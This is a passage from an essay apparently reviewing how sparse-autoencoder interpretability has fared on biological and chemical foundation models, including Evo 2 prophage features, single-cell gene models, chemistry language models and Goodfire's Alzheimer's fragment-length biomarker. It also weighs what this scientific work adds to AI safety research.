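The feature did well for one that emerged without labelled prophages, but existing tools did considerably better. It marked prophages cleanly in some genomes and was noisy in others. LeAnn Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some bacteria, or may spread the signal over several features.

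A feature could still help find unfamiliar viruses, which tools based on known genes may miss. The researchers pooled the predictions of seventeen DNA models and found 305 candidate regions outside the published annotations, 22 of which they judged to be likely prophages. This search relied on the models' predictions, so biologists can search this way without interpreting any features.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes using the model to design DNA that is more or less accessible to a cell's machinery in particular places, with results that experiments confirmed. Other predictive models guided the search through Evo 2's outputs for these designs. The experiments are good evidence that Evo 2 is useful for biology, but not that its SAE features are useful.

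### Genes that are active together

Features that match known biological labels can still mislead scientists who want to know what causes what. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted over 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. The features reflected much known biology, such as which proteins interact, but gave little sign that the models had learned which genes control others. Even a test using data from several tissues found evidence of this for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off.

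In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov switched off features in the models and recorded which later features changed. He then compared the implied effects on genes with the results of experiments that had suppressed real genes. The implied direction of the effect was right 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models mostly encode which genes tend to be active together. An accurate causal diagram of a model can therefore provide little information about causes in a cell.

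*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* found that adding scores derived from attention patterns to basic information about each gene did not improve predictions of which genes an intervention would affect.

The published version of the tracing study, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, also warns that researchers who select features because they match annotations will overestimate how much biology a model's features contain, and recommends reporting results for random features as well. The two models agree on 1,142 relationships, which the paper offers as predictions for laboratory tests.

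### Chemistry models

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, and language models can learn from millions of these lines. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies one such model, SMI-TED, which condenses each molecule into 768 numbers. The researchers trained SAEs to reconstruct these numbers from the most active features, and chose an SAE whose reconstructions could be decoded into the original molecules. This check is more meaningful than reconstruction error alone, because a small numerical error could turn one molecule into another.

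Two other studies compare models' internals with known chemistry. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) sets up a controlled test of whether SAE features detect parts of molecules better than the model's raw activations do. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compresses the activations of a drug-design model from 256 numbers to 128 and correlates the results with properties such as polarity. It cautions that this compression shows how the activations are organised overall but cannot support claims about individual features.

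Chemistry is a good place to test interpretability methods because ordinary software can identify the parts of a molecule exactly. A discovery would have to go beyond detecting those parts, since software can already do that. It would need a feature that matches no known property, a prediction about an untested molecule, and an experiment that confirms the prediction.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

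The strongest medical case comes from Goodfire's 2026 work with the company Prima Mente. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduces Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of DNA and its chemical marks. The model can help detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Prima Mente needed to narrow down which signals the model was using before the company could validate them in experiments and move towards regulatory approval.

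Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers did this:

1. They trained probes on the model's last layer, which showed that it encoded both the length of each DNA fragment and its methylation, a chemical mark that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's.
2. They trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
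3. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate signals. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90% of random resamplings of the training patients, and used these in a simple statistical model called logistic regression.

The simple model was trained on 81 people and tested on 25 from a separate study. The table uses the same measure as DeepMind's probe tests. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

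| Signals used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. The fragment-length model seems to work on a second group of patients, which is more outside confirmation than most SAE features have. But 25 people are too few to show how well it works or whether it is better than methylation, since the confidence intervals overlap widely. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, and says validation in larger groups is under way.

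The probes had already narrowed the likely signals to methylation and fragment length, and the researchers later built a simple model for each. They could have identified fragment length more simply from those two models, without an SAE. But the SAE showed which signal Pleiades relied on, which led the researchers to prioritize a signal they had not expected to matter most. This is valuable when there are thousands of possible signals and only 81 patients, because testing many ideas on so few people is likely to produce false leads.

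Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model on its *Life Sciences* page. The claim seems premature without results from more patients. The method also required much less than full reverse engineering, since the researchers only had to find which signals one classifier used.

### What science can do for interpretability

Scientific customers could help pay for methods that are also useful for safety research. Goodfire describes its mission as solving the technical problem of aligning powerful AI, and it also works with companies that train other kinds of models. Some of the same tools are used in both kinds of work. For example, BatchTopK, the training method that made crosscoders more reliable for comparing chatbots, also produced the dictionaries for Evo 2 and Pleiades. But a biotechnology company pays for answers about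 disease, so its money will support safety research only where both require the same methods.

Science also offers ways to test interpretability that are hard to find in safety work. Researchers can compare a protein feature with decades of experiments, but they have no independent record of what a chatbot "suspects". However, laboratory experiments usually test whether a scientific finding is true, while safety auditors mainly need to know what the model relied on. If fragment length turned out to reflect how hospitals stored their blood samples, the biomarker would be useless, but Goodfire's account of what the model relied on would still be correct.

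The discoveries are not AI safety tools. A better test for Alzheimer's could be very useful, but it would not help anyone find a hidden goal in a chatbot. It is also uncertain how much interpretability added, since researchers who knew about fragment lengths in cancer might soon have tried them in other diseases anyway.

People who want the scientific result can also pay for it directly, as they could with the Super Collider's promised medical benefits. *FINGERS-7B* describes a model that combines genetic, metabolic and clinical data to detect Alzheimer's before symptoms appear. The model scored 0.92 on a scale like the one in Goodfire's study, although the patients and the task were different. Someone who wanted a better blood test could also spend the money on samples from more patients, which Goodfire's finding needs anyway.
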